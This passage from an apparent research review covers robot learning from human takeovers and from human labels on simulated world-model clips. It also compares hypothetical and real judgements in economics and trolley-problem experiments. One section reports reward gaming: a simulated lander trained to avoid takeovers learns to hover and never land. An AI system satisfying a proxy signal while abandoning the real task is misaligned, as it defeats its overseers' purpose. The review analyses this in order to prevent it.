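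| Task and supervisor's own skill | RLIF, takeovers timed by value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Turning a pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the supervisor walked badly but its well-timed takeovers taught the robot to walk as well as the reference expert. When the same supervisor took over at random, the robot learned almost nothing.

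However, the value function that timed these takeovers was fitted to much better data than the weak supervisors' own behaviour. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one fitted to the behaviour of a 10% expert, the score in the second row fell from 103 to 34. RLIF can therefore learn from supervisors who perform the task poorly, as long as their takeovers are well timed.

Their theory gives the same picture. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ the value of the one RLIF learns. Under their assumptions,

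$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}}, \; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta \epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

$V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the supervisor's own behaviour, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the behaviour they use as a standard when judging the robot. The first term depends on the larger of the two. In the second term, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's choices, and $\delta$ is how much worse an action has to be before the supervisor steps in. If a supervisor doesn't recognise a danger, $\delta$ has to be as large as the harm, and the guarantee is of little use.

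A person supervised RLIF's two tests on a real robot arm. After five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test attempts after 20 minutes of training, including resets and computing. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95% of the time. These tests confirm that a robot can learn a task from the timing of a person's takeovers, though neither task put anyone at risk.

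### Rating the person's action above the robot's

RLIF doesn't assume that the supervisor's corrections are any good. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that relies on those corrections much more. Proxy value propagation gives a high value to what the person did and a low value to the action they overrode. Temporal-difference learning, the standard way of estimating an action's value from the value of what follows, then spreads these values to steps that nobody labelled.

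Suppose the high and low values are 1 and −1 and the discount is 0.9. The operator takes over at a gap of 0.6 m, so steering away there is worth 1 and carrying straight on is worth −1. The value of the previous action, which brought the robot to 0.6 m, depends on what the current policy would do there. If it would carry straight on, the previous action is worth −0.9. Once the policy has learned to steer away, the same action is worth 0.9, because it leads to a state where the policy picks the action worth 1.

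In this example, the robot learns to make the correction but not to avoid needing it. That is fine if steering away at 0.6 m always works. RLIF would keep penalising the robot's approach as long as the operator kept stepping in.

HACO (human-AI copilot optimisation), an earlier algorithm from the same research group, also learns high values for human actions, but it separately trains the policy to need fewer takeovers. In the original experiments on proxy value propagation, people supervised simulated agents, including a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. PVP4Real adapts the method to real machines.

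### Corrections for places the robot never went

All these methods start from states that the robot reached. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also uses a takeover to label states that the robot would have reached if nobody had stepped in.

At regular intervals, a short-term predictor works out where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. The supervisor sees this path as a line of dots on the screen and takes over if it leads to trouble. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) then assumes that the person's action is better than the robot's in the current state and in the next few predicted ones. For each such state $\tilde s$, training minimises

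$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big)$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action and $a_n$ is the robot's. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the one in the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta \log \pi$ in place of the reward. Minimising the loss makes the person's action more likely relative to the robot's. A second term trains the policy to imitate the person's actions in the states where they drove.

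If the operator takes over from the pavement robot at a gap of 1 m and steers gently to the left, PPL can therefore record that steering left is also better than carrying on at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 m. This provides a label for 0.6 m without the robot going that close. ReQueST also gets its labels from hypothetical behaviour, but PPL's predictions start from a real situation and cover only a moment, so errors have less time to build up.

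The weakness is that an action the operator chose at 1 m may be wrong closer in. A gentle turn may be right at 1 m but far too little at 0.6 m, where the operator would have turned hard or stopped. Labels further along the path cover more of the danger but are more often wrong. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both the error from limited coverage and the error from wrong labels. On their driving task, four predicted steps worked best, and longer ranges eventually made the policy worse.

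### Twelve minutes in MetaDrive

Cai and colleagues had five university students supervise a car in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. All five held driving licences and practised beforehand. A PPL training run took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, and people drove for 2,900 of those steps. The policy then completed 76% of its test drives without help, while a person driving the same car completed 95%.

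The researchers also trained each method with a neural network as the supervisor. The network followed the same takeover rule every time.

| Method | Steps driven by people | Test success, people supervising | Test success, network supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% | 11% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 36% |
| Proxy value propagation | 4,900 | 46% | 56% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 80% |

The last figure is from a run of 6,000 steps, and the others are from runs of 10,000. PPL's lead when the network supervised can't come from the dots on the screen, because the network used the same predictions for every method. When Cai and colleagues removed the preference term and kept only the imitation, success in 10,000-step runs supervised by the network fell from 81% to 42%. So most of the gain seems to come from the labels on predicted states.

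Every method in the table did worse with people than with the network, which suggests that simulated supervisors make learning from takeovers look easier than it is. EIL did surprisingly poorly after its success with the model car. This may be partly because, on the model car, EIL only had to weigh a few measurements that engineers had chosen, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, whereas the MetaDrive policy received 259 sensor readings.

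PPL has run only in simulation. A real car would need a predictor that doesn't rely on the simulator, so Cai and colleagues tried a simple physical model of the car that assumes everyone else on the road stands still. With the network supervising, the success rate was 78%, almost as good as before. This is encouraging for predictions of a second or less, but the model leaves out events such as a pedestrian stepping into the robot's path.

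### Predicting when the operator will step in

Some systems define the goal without using takeovers. HIL-SERL, which taught robot arms to insert memory sticks and assemble timing belts, has a separate reward for completing the task. It stores people's corrections with its other experience and trains on all of it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

This works well for assembly, but rewarding only success can hide danger. If the operator rescues the pavement robot at 0.6 m and it then reaches its destination, it still receives the full reward, and the near miss only delays it slightly.

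Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, keep a task reward and add a warning. Their system, WHIRL, trains a small learned simulator that looks one step ahead. It predicts the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and the probability $\hat p$ that the operator will be in control. One part of the policy's training then favours actions with a high value of

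$$\hat r - \hat d - 0.4\,\hat p - u$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\hat d$ is the probability that the attempt ends and $u$ is the disagreement between five copies of the simulator. If the probability of a takeover rises from 5% to 80% as the pavement robot closes in, the penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.32. The robot receives this warning before the operator touches the joystick.

WHIRL multiplies the whole expression by a factor that shrinks as the copies disagree more, which limits the effect of bad predictions. At a disagreement of 0.06, the factor reduces the expression to about 5% of its full value. But this also weakens the warning in unfamiliar states, where the robot may need it most.

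One operator trained a real robot hand with 16 joints on five tasks, such as picking up a Lego brick and opening a drawer. WHIRL's policies succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts without help, compared with 60% to 83% for similar training with takeovers but no simulator. Near the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the simulator.

The takeover warning accounts for only part of this. On the two tasks where Yin and colleagues kept the simulator but switched off the warning, the robot took longer to reach the point where it hardly needed help. They don't report success rates for that version. They also trained each method only once per task, with an operator who knew which method was running.

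### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

If takeovers are the only source of reward, the pavement robot can get a perfect score by never leaving its depot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a similar loophole in a simulated Moon lander. A program took over whenever the lander descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

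They explain the problem with a measure of how often a policy takes each action in each state, written $d(s,a)$. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability that an action triggers a takeover, the policy's takeover rate is

$$\mathcal I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Many policies can share the lowest possible takeover rate, and the takeovers provide no basis for choosing among them. The supervision is informative if all of these policies would earn similar true rewards. For example, if the operator never steps in for cyclists who approach from behind, a robot that swerves into them and earns −100 has the same takeover rate as one that passes everyone at 1 m and earns 9.

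Pronovost and colleagues break the tie with a policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task, such as one trained on demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, penalises both takeovers and departures from this earlier policy. On the lander, RIFT learned to touch down instead of hovering as RLIF had.

RIFT also worked well with an unreliable supervisor. When the supervising program randomly missed 95% of the moments when it should have taken over, RIFT still landed 97% of the time and RLIF 53%. When needless takeovers interrupted about 90% of episodes, RIFT landed 91% of the time and RLIF 67%. Late takeovers barely affected RIFT. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

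### What makes people step in?

Real supervisors take over for many reasons besides danger. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people guiding robot arms tend to step in when the robot struggles with a difficult part of the task. Cai and colleagues told their students to put safety first but also to correct driving that didn't match their own preferences. Yin and colleagues' operator stepped in when the hand was about to leave its workspace or drop an object.

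A fixed penalty of −1 treats all of these alike. Suppose the pavement robot can take one of two routes. On the first, it always gets stuck at a high kerb and the operator has to lift it over. On the second, it passes through a crowd, and half the time the operator has to stop it from hitting somebody. The average penalty is −1 for the kerb route and −0.5 for the crowd route, so a robot trained with RLIF learns to go through the crowd. Recording the reason for each takeover would let designers weight the two kinds differently, as DROPJ does with its safety justifications.

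Yin and colleagues recognise that takeovers partly reflect the operator's habits. They left the takeover prediction out of WHIRL's reward because it "predicts operator behavior, not task cost". They also warn that the system might need to be recalibrated for a more or less cautious operator.

Dangers that the operator misses are harder to deal with than unnecessary takeovers. If the operator overlooks half of all close passes at random, the average penalty for a close pass shrinks from −1 to −0.5, which still teaches the robot to keep away. RIFT's tolerance of missed takeovers depends on the average penalty staying negative. But if the operator always overlooks a particular danger, the robot receives no penalty for it, however long it trains.

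In Pronovost and colleagues' lander experiment, for example, the supervising program reacted only to horizontal measurements, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which that program never tried to prevent. EIL would go further and treat a missed danger as approval. If the pavement robot brushed past a cyclist while the operator was looking away, EIL would record the manoeuvre as good enough.

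## Can a learned simulator show dangers missing from its data?

A person watching simulated clips has time to notice the robot brushing against the cyclist, which the operator missed, as long as the simulator shows it. But the pavement robot's recordings contain no such accident, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Rahtz and colleagues assume only that a person can recognise when behaviour is unsafe or becoming unsafe. If they are right, recordings of near-unsafe states are often enough. Critics reply that a simulator fitted to safe recordings has no basis for predicting a collision and may show the robot passing safely. Kazantzidis and colleagues are closer to the critics and recommend including some failures in the recordings.

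### Removing every accident from the data

Rahtz and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question. The recordings used to train their main simulators included a few accidents caused by contractors' mistakes. For the test, they removed every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, fitted new simulators to the remaining data, had contractors sketch rewards for clips from these simulators, and trained new reward models. Reusing the old sketches would have spoiled the test, because those described clips from simulators fitted to real falls.

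The new agents were about as safe as the originals, with no significant difference in either version of the arena. For each version, the researchers trained three reward models and ran each through five sets of 100 episodes. But all three models used the same simulator and set of sketches, so the test provides little evidence about how much the result would vary with another simulator.

The labelling rules explain much of this success, because contractors marked down any close approach to an edge or a block, even if no accident followed. The recordings also included the edges of the arena, so the simulator had plenty of data on how an edge looks from nearby. The reward model could learn to penalise that view, and the agent could turn back before reaching areas the recordings didn't cover, so it hardly mattered what the simulator showed beyond the edge.

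The planner probably helped too. It considered only plans in which the agent turned for a while and then walked forwards, so the agent faced the way it was going. To check a simulator by hand, Rahtz and colleagues suggest trying to walk off the edge backwards. An agent doing that would see only safe floor, so the reward model, which scored one image at a time, would not penalise it.

### Why a cup is harder than a cliff

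Rahtz and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well for their example of a porcelain cup held above a stone floor. Just before the drop, the camera image looks the same as when the robot is carrying the cup safely, so a person can't mark it as dangerous without also penalising safe carrying. To learn that letting go is bad, the reward model needs a clip of the fall, so the simulator has to predict what happens when the gripper opens in mid-air. If the gripper opens only above tables in the recordings, the simulator might show the cup coming to rest on a table that isn't there.

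They suggest two ways around this. Engineers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain. Alternatively, the rewards for carrying the cup properly might be enough to keep the gripper closed, in which case the reward model would not need to learn about falls. But the second approach fails when the danger lies between the agent and its goal. In the arena with red blocks, the agent had to learn to avoid the blocks to reach the apples.

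A pavement robot faces some dangers that become visible as it approaches and others that give no warning. When the robot heads towards a pedestrian, people can see the danger growing and label the approach as unsafe. A patch of ice hidden under fallen leaves shows no sign of danger before the wheels slip.

### Staging accidents for the recordings

Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend recording past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups. For Car Racing, they drove mostly safely but sometimes left the road on purpose. They didn't test their method without those excursions, so their recommendation is based on judgement rather than on a comparison like the one by Rahtz and colleagues.

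The two groups also disagree less than they first appear to. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that where an accident would be catastrophic, as at a cliff, being close to the edge should itself count as unsafe, and that engineers can record this under controlled conditions. Both groups suggest using plastic cups. They differ mainly over accidents that people can foresee and engineers can stage cheaply, such as bumping into a post.

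A staged accident doesn't have to reproduce the damage. Foam barriers can show how a car moves up to the moment of contact, and a person can judge how bad the real collision would be. But that person has to know what the props stand for, since a plastic cup bouncing on a stone floor looks harmless unless they know it represents a breakable one.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested how much their simulator's quality mattered. When they trained it on only 25 recorded drives instead of 600, it could barely reproduce bends, but DROPJ's car scored only slightly worse and still mostly kept off the grass. With a simulator trained on 10 drives, the car could hardly drive. A crude simulator can be enough to teach a simple rule such as staying on the road, provided that it shows both road and grass.

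Changing the colour of either the road or the grass made little difference to how the finished agent drove, but changing both made it drive much worse. The researchers think the reward model had associated grey with safety and green with danger. It might therefore fail to recognise a danger that was neither colour, even if the simulator drew it correctly.

### The same situation with different actions

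Recordings can also mislead a simulator by showing too few actions, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, show with a short proof. Suppose that the robot in the recordings always follows one rule, so that its action in situation $x$ is $\pi(x)$. Let $f(x,a)$ be any model that predicts the outcome of action $a$, and define a second model that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

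In every recording, $a = \pi(x)$, so the two models make identical predictions and have the same training error. If the pavement robot always steered away from pedestrians in its recordings, a simulator that predicted a safe pass no matter what the robot did would fit those recordings perfectly.

Xu and colleagues point out that a trained network won't necessarily take this shortcut, because it may learn about other actions from similar situations. But the proof suggests another reason the test without accidents went well. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors had deliberately varied how they moved, and the software randomly changed the size of each movement. The filtered recordings contained no falls, but they probably still showed people doing many different things near the edge. Recordings of a careful delivery robot would also contain no accidents, but they would be much less varied.

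### How prediction errors accumulate

Even a simulator that can depict collisions will miss one if it loses track of the pedestrian. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so mistakes carry over. Suppose that every step adds 1 cm to the error in the pedestrian's position and enlarges the existing error by 10%. If $e_k$ is the error in centimetres after $k$ steps, then

$$e_{k+1} = 1.1\,e_k + 1$$

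Starting from zero, the error is 16 cm after 10 steps and 57 cm after 20. If errors added up without growing, it would be 20 cm after 20 steps. At 57 cm, a pass that the simulator shows with a 0.5 m gap could be a collision.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces such errors through a simulator's encoder, predictor and decoder. Each part can fail outside its training data, and the later parts pass on and amplify earlier mistakes. The paper calls the result a hallucination when it looks plausible but no longer matches reality.

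Under the strict standard in *MEND* (2026), a simulated trajectory is free of hallucination only if the prediction at every step is valid. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all $H$ steps are valid is $0.99^H$. The table gives this probability for the trajectory lengths that Rahtz and colleagues used.

| Use of the simulator | Steps | Chance that every step is valid |
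|---|---|---|
| A clip for a person to label | 50 | 61% |
| One plan | 100 | 37% |
| A full episode | 900 | 0.01% |

To have a 90% chance of simulating a full episode without an invalid step, the simulator could get only about one step in 8,500 wrong. Real errors aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they help explain why Rahtz and colleagues could use their simulator for short clips and not for checking a finished agent over a whole episode.

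Short clips limit the accumulation, but they only show dangers close to where they start. The simulator also can't reliably place objects that are out of view at the start. In the arena with red blocks, it put the blocks in arbitrary positions if the first image didn't show them. The researchers dealt with this by starting the agent where the blocks were more likely to be in view. That wouldn't work for a cyclist approaching the pavement robot from behind, because nobody can arrange for the cyclist to be in the robot's first image.

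### Simulators biased towards success

Newer video simulators produce much sharper pictures, but their training data often show robots succeeding. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a video model received an instruction describing a robot failing to lift a milk carton, but it generated a clean, realistic video of the robot lifting it. *MiraBench* attributes this to a learned "success prior", meaning the model generates the outcome most common in its training data.

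Xu and colleagues measured the problem on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from some point onwards, for example by releasing the cup too early, and ran the altered actions on the robot. They then gave the actions from 71 real failures to a simulator they had adapted to the scene using only successes. In 65 cases, an automatic image comparison found that the simulator's prediction looked more like the recorded success than the recorded failure.

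The proposed remedy, CureWM, continues the simulator's training on real failures as well as successes. With 90 failures added, the simulator made 10 of 30 new failures look like successes, compared with 27 of 30 after the same amount of extra training on successes alone. Three people also judged clips of 15 failures without knowing which simulator had made them. By majority vote, 8 of the 15 looked like successes before CureWM and none did afterwards. The automatic comparison had given counts of 13 and 6, so it overstated the problem but correctly showed an improvement.

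The gains from training on the cup failures didn't clearly carry over when the robot had to pick up a cube. In simulated tasks, leaving one type of failure out of the training data gave uneven results for that type. This supports the critics, because even a simulator trained on some failures can't be relied on to predict different ones.

Correcting the bias can also create false alarms. In one set of simulated tasks, CureWM reduced the share of failures that the model rated as successes from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In another set, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. Designers need to know both error rates before they can trust a simulator's warnings.

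### Using people to find faults in the simulator

CureWM needs a robot to carry out the failures. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a simulator without recording new accidents. They altered recorded movements so that a gripper might miss its target, and had the simulator generate videos of what would follow. They had no real videos for comparison, but people can still spot some mistakes, such as an object rising with a gripper that never grasped it.

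Annotators marked faults like this in about 45,000 videos, and a vision-language model learned to predict their marks. Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the simulator to produce videos with fewer predicted faults. They tested it on 160 altered movements. Three people checked the videos without knowing which simulator had made them, and the share with faulty interactions between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%.

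They also tested whether DreamTrue predicted success and failure correctly. Four robot policies made 240 attempts at three tasks that use two arms, and people judged the predicted videos from DreamTrue and an earlier simulator, Ctrl-World.

| Simulator | Average error in predicted success rate | Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | Successes shown as failures, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 12.9 percentage points | 26 | 13 |
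| DreamTrue | 7.1 percentage points | 12 | 11 |

Most of the improvement came from showing fewer failures as successes. That mistake is more dangerous than showing a success as a failure, and DreamTrue still made it for one failure in twelve. The true outcomes came from an engineered simulator, not from real robots. DreamTrue also differs from Ctrl-World in its training data and in how it represents the robot's movements, so the human labels may account for only part of the gain. The fall from 48% to 6% is better evidence for the labels, because both figures come from the same simulator, before and after that stage of training.

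### Would the real robot have done the same?

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) call the property these tests measure "outcome preservation". A simulated trajectory has this property if it ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would. They explain that without it, a policy can look better than it is. The pavement robot needs the equivalent for harm, so that a clip ends in a collision if and only if the real manoeuvre would.

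Wan and colleagues note that when no real trial is available, a person has to judge from the video whether the outcome is right. A person can spot an obvious error, such as a floating cup, but can't tell from a clip whether a real pedestrian would have stepped aside. To check that, researchers have to compare the simulator with reality.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports such a comparison by Google DeepMind. The video simulator ranked eight robot policies accurately on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, but it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Not every video simulator is therefore biased towards success.

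The team then used the simulator to look for dangers. They generated pictures of the robot's table with hazards on it and used a language model to keep only the scenes in which safety depended on what the robot did. In one simulated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without removing a pair of scissors. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved unsafely in the same way.

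This is good evidence that a simulator can reveal dangers before anyone has seen the robot cause them. Like Waymo's driving simulator, the video model had already learned from a large set of general videos, so it didn't need the robot's own recordings to learn what hands and laptops look like.

But the team describe checking dangers the simulator had already found. They don't report how many of its warnings were false, and they didn't look for real accidents in scenes it showed as safe. The test therefore shows the simulator can find some dangers, but not how many it misses. The videos also lasted only eight seconds, and the simulator had trouble with contact involving small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

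### Which errors can more labels repair?

A simulator can mislead the people who label its clips in three ways, and extra labels help with some much more than others.

| Error | Example for the pavement robot | What extra labels on its behaviour do |
|---|---|---|
| The danger never appears | No clip includes a cyclist approaching from behind | Help only if other clips show a warning that people can recognise |
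| The danger looks harmless | The robot would hit a pedestrian, but the clip shows a clear gap | Make the reward model more confident in the mistake |
| Something harmless looks dangerous | The robot would stop safely on a dry verge, but the clip shows it sliding into the road | Teach the robot to avoid a safe manoeuvre |

A danger may never appear in a learned simulator because nobody has tried the actions that lead to it. In that case, a search like ReQueST's or a person driving in the simulator could find it. If the simulator can't produce the danger at all, the designers need other data, such as staged accidents or general videos. Labels on near-unsafe states can make up for the missing data only for dangers that people can foresee.

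The most serious error a simulator can make is to show a dangerous manoeuvre as safe, because people who rate the clip honestly will reinforce the error. They see the robot pass an obstacle with room to spare and rate the clip highly, so the reward model learns to favour the manoeuvre. If the robot plans with the same simulator, it also predicts a clear gap, and nothing reveals the error until the real collision.

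People can help by labelling the simulator's mistakes as well as the robot's behaviour. DreamTrue shows that this works for visible faults, and it would probably catch a robot passing straight through a pedestrian. It wouldn't catch a simulated pedestrian who steps aside when the real one would have stood still, because both look natural. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which may reward a plausible but physically wrong video when something blocks the camera's view. Training on real failures, as CureWM does, can correct such errors, but someone has to carry out those failures, which is acceptable for dropping a cup but not for hitting a pedestrian.

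Skipping faulty clips avoids some false labels, but if the simulator is worst at depicting accidents, skipping them will also leave accidents with the fewest labels. In the DROPJ experiments, two labellers both skipped 172 of 600 queries, partly because of hallucinations.

Automatic checks could have the same effect. *MEND* describes a detector that flags suspicious predictions so the system can correct them immediately or save them for retraining the simulator. But if the detector learned what is normal from safe recordings, it might flag a correctly predicted collision, and the system might then replace it with a more ordinary outcome.

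When the simulator makes a harmless manoeuvre look dangerous, the robot usually becomes slower or less useful. In an emergency, though, a false alarm can cause an accident. If the simulator wrongly shows the robot sliding off a dry verge, the robot may swerve towards a cyclist instead. Engineers could correct this by driving onto an empty verge and recording what happens. But they don't know in advance which simulated accidents are false alarms, so they would have to choose trials that would hurt nobody even if the simulator were right.

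## Do people judge hypothetical behaviour as they would judge real behaviour?

Even if every clip from the pavement robot's simulator showed exactly what would happen, the reward model could still be wrong, because people might not judge a clip as they would judge the real event. Someone watching at a desk might see the robot pass 0.6 m from a pedestrian and call it fine, but jump out of the way and call it dangerous if they were that pedestrian.

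Every method that collects feedback on simulated behaviour relies on people judging it much as they would judge real behaviour. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from economics and moral psychology, where researchers have compared what people say about imagined choices with what they do when the choice is real.

### Which differences would matter?

Some gaps between clips and reality would do no harm. Let $r(\tau)$ be the score a person would give trajectory $\tau$ in reality, and $b(\tau)$ the amount that watching a clip adds to it. The answer to a preference query about trajectories A and B then depends on

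$$\big(r(\tau^A) - r(\tau^B)\big) + \big(b(\tau^A) - b(\tau^B)\big)$$

If clips raise every score equally, the second bracket is zero and the answers don't change. They can change when clips affect some behaviour more than others. The table gives invented scores for the pavement robot, which can either squeeze past a pedestrian immediately or wait ten seconds for more room.

| How clips change the scores | Squeezing past | Waiting | Chance that a person prefers squeezing past |
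|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Every score rises by 3 | 5 | 7 | 12% |
| Every score halves | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Only the close pass gains 3, because it looks less alarming | 5 | 4 | 73% |

Only the last change reverses the preference. Halving the scores doesn't change their order, although it would matter if designers added the learned reward to a hand-written one. Labels such as "unsafe" are more easily affected than comparisons, because a shift in every score can move a clip from safe to unsafe or back.

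*Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) makes the same point about economics experiments. Researchers usually test whether average answers differ between real and hypothetical choices, but this doesn't show whether the difference between two options also changes. When Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments, the two measures often led to different conclusions and sometimes had opposite signs. So the size of the average gap wouldn't show whether comparisons of clips are reliable.

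### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the average gap most thoroughly for willingness to pay. They ask some people what they would pay for something and have others, or the same people, spend real money on it. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 131 such studies and found that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent. For consumer goods alone, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller average gap of 21% across 77 studies. Another common estimate, 35%, comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues), an earlier paper covering 28 studies.

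It is unclear whether asking for comparisons brings hypothetical answers closer to real behaviour. Schmidt and Bijmolt examined methods that infer a price from people's choices between products, much as a reward model infers rewards from preferences. These methods overstated real spending by about 10 percentage points more than asking for a price directly. Penn and Hu, by contrast, found that choice experiments reduced the overstatement. The findings may differ partly because Penn and Hu covered a wider range of goods, including public ones such as environmental protection.

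These figures don't carry over directly to rating a robot. People can be generous in an imaginary purchase because they don't have to pay, whereas a labeller pays nothing whether the behaviour in a clip is real or simulated. The closest parallel is a trade-off between safety and delay. A labeller who isn't waiting for a parcel may say that the robot should always stop for pedestrians, and then complain when their own delivery is half an hour late. If the parallel holds, training on ratings of clips would make the robot too cautious.

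*In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (Crane, 2018) reports Penn and Hu's estimates of how much three remedies reduced the gap between stated and actual willingness to pay: 41% for warning people about the bias, 95% for stressing that their answers had consequences, and 99% for asking how certain they were. A labelling screen could easily include a question about certainty, but a remedy for overstated spending may not help people judge a close pass that looks less alarming on a screen than it would in person.

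### Mice, meals and electric shocks

Moral psychology comes closer to the robot's situation, because the choices involve harm to others. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a real version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a person can divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Each participant entered a laboratory with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the participants didn't know that.

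Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who only read a description, 34% said they would not press it. All the students had rated ten imaginary dilemmas beforehand. Those ratings predicted what people said about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what people did in the laboratory. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculate that the laboratory group was large enough to have at least a 97% chance of revealing a link as strong as the one in the other group. However, the students who read about the mice did so straight after rating the dilemmas, whereas the others visited the laboratory one to two weeks later, so answering similar questions in one sitting may explain some of the stronger link.

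Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, doubt that the participants believed in the shocks. On average, the students were 55% sure that the machine would deliver none. Only 12 were completely sure, though, and leaving the sceptics out did not change the findings. Colman and colleagues also point to their earlier experiment, which used no deception and found a gap in the other direction. People could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would then lose a meal.

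| Choice | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

The gap is hard to correct because its direction changes with the type of harm, the victims or something else that differed between the experiments. If people were always more willing to act in reality, designers could adjust every answer by the same amount.

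*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study, asked 794 participants to decide whether two human volunteers would receive a real, painful shock or a third would receive it instead. Answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted these choices "moderately", which weakens the conclusion from the mouse study, though Bostyn describes the link as "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. How close participants stood to the volunteers made no significant difference to their choices, which is some evidence against the idea that people choose differently in reality just because the victims are nearer.

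### Judging somebody else's choice

Participants in all these experiments predicted their own behaviour, whereas a labeller judges what a machine did. People's judgements can differ from their behaviour. In another version of the meals experiment, which Colman and colleagues also describe, people judged it more acceptable to click a switch than to drag a child's photo into the path of the threat, but there was no significant difference in how often they did each. A gap between predicted and real actions may therefore not affect judgements.

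*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) tested the judgements of more than 1,200 people, who each read one of several stories about a man called Peter. In the version closest to everyday life, five game-show contestants were about to lose their prize money, and Peter could press a button so that one other contestant lost it instead. When the prizes were £200,000, readers were more likely to say he should press the button if he was in the audience than if he was a contestant.

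The researchers then staged a game in the laboratory for real winnings, and other people judged the choice as it happened. This time, the people judging were more inclined to say that a contestant should press the button than that an audience member should. Their ratings of whether pressing it was morally right no longer depended on the person's role.

This result is more worrying for preference queries than the doubling of stated spending, because the difference between two cases changed sign. But the stakes changed too. The laboratory game involved small sums, and in the written version with £10 prizes, the difference between audience member and contestant was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that comparisons can reverse between a story and a real event, but not how much of the reversal is due to the event being real. Watching a clip may also be closer to watching the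 event than reading a story is.

### What a clip leaves out

Driving adds a complication that the game show lacks, because a passenger feels the car brake and swerve, while a viewer has to infer speed and force from pictures. Generated pictures may lack the necessary cues. When Kazantzidis and colleagues labelled single moments of simulated driving, they couldn't clearly see whether the car had reached a new patch of road, so they inferred it from the accelerator reading on the screen and how close the next bend was. A clip of the pavement robot could also display its speed, but reading "2 metres per second" is not much like having a heavy machine approach you.

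When a clip is blurred, people have to guess what it shows or skip it. ReQueST's search makes this worse when it favours informative clips over realistic ones, because viewers then have to imagine more of the scene. Even when a clip is sharp and correct, viewers may make different assumptions about what it leaves out, such as whether a pedestrian has seen the robot.

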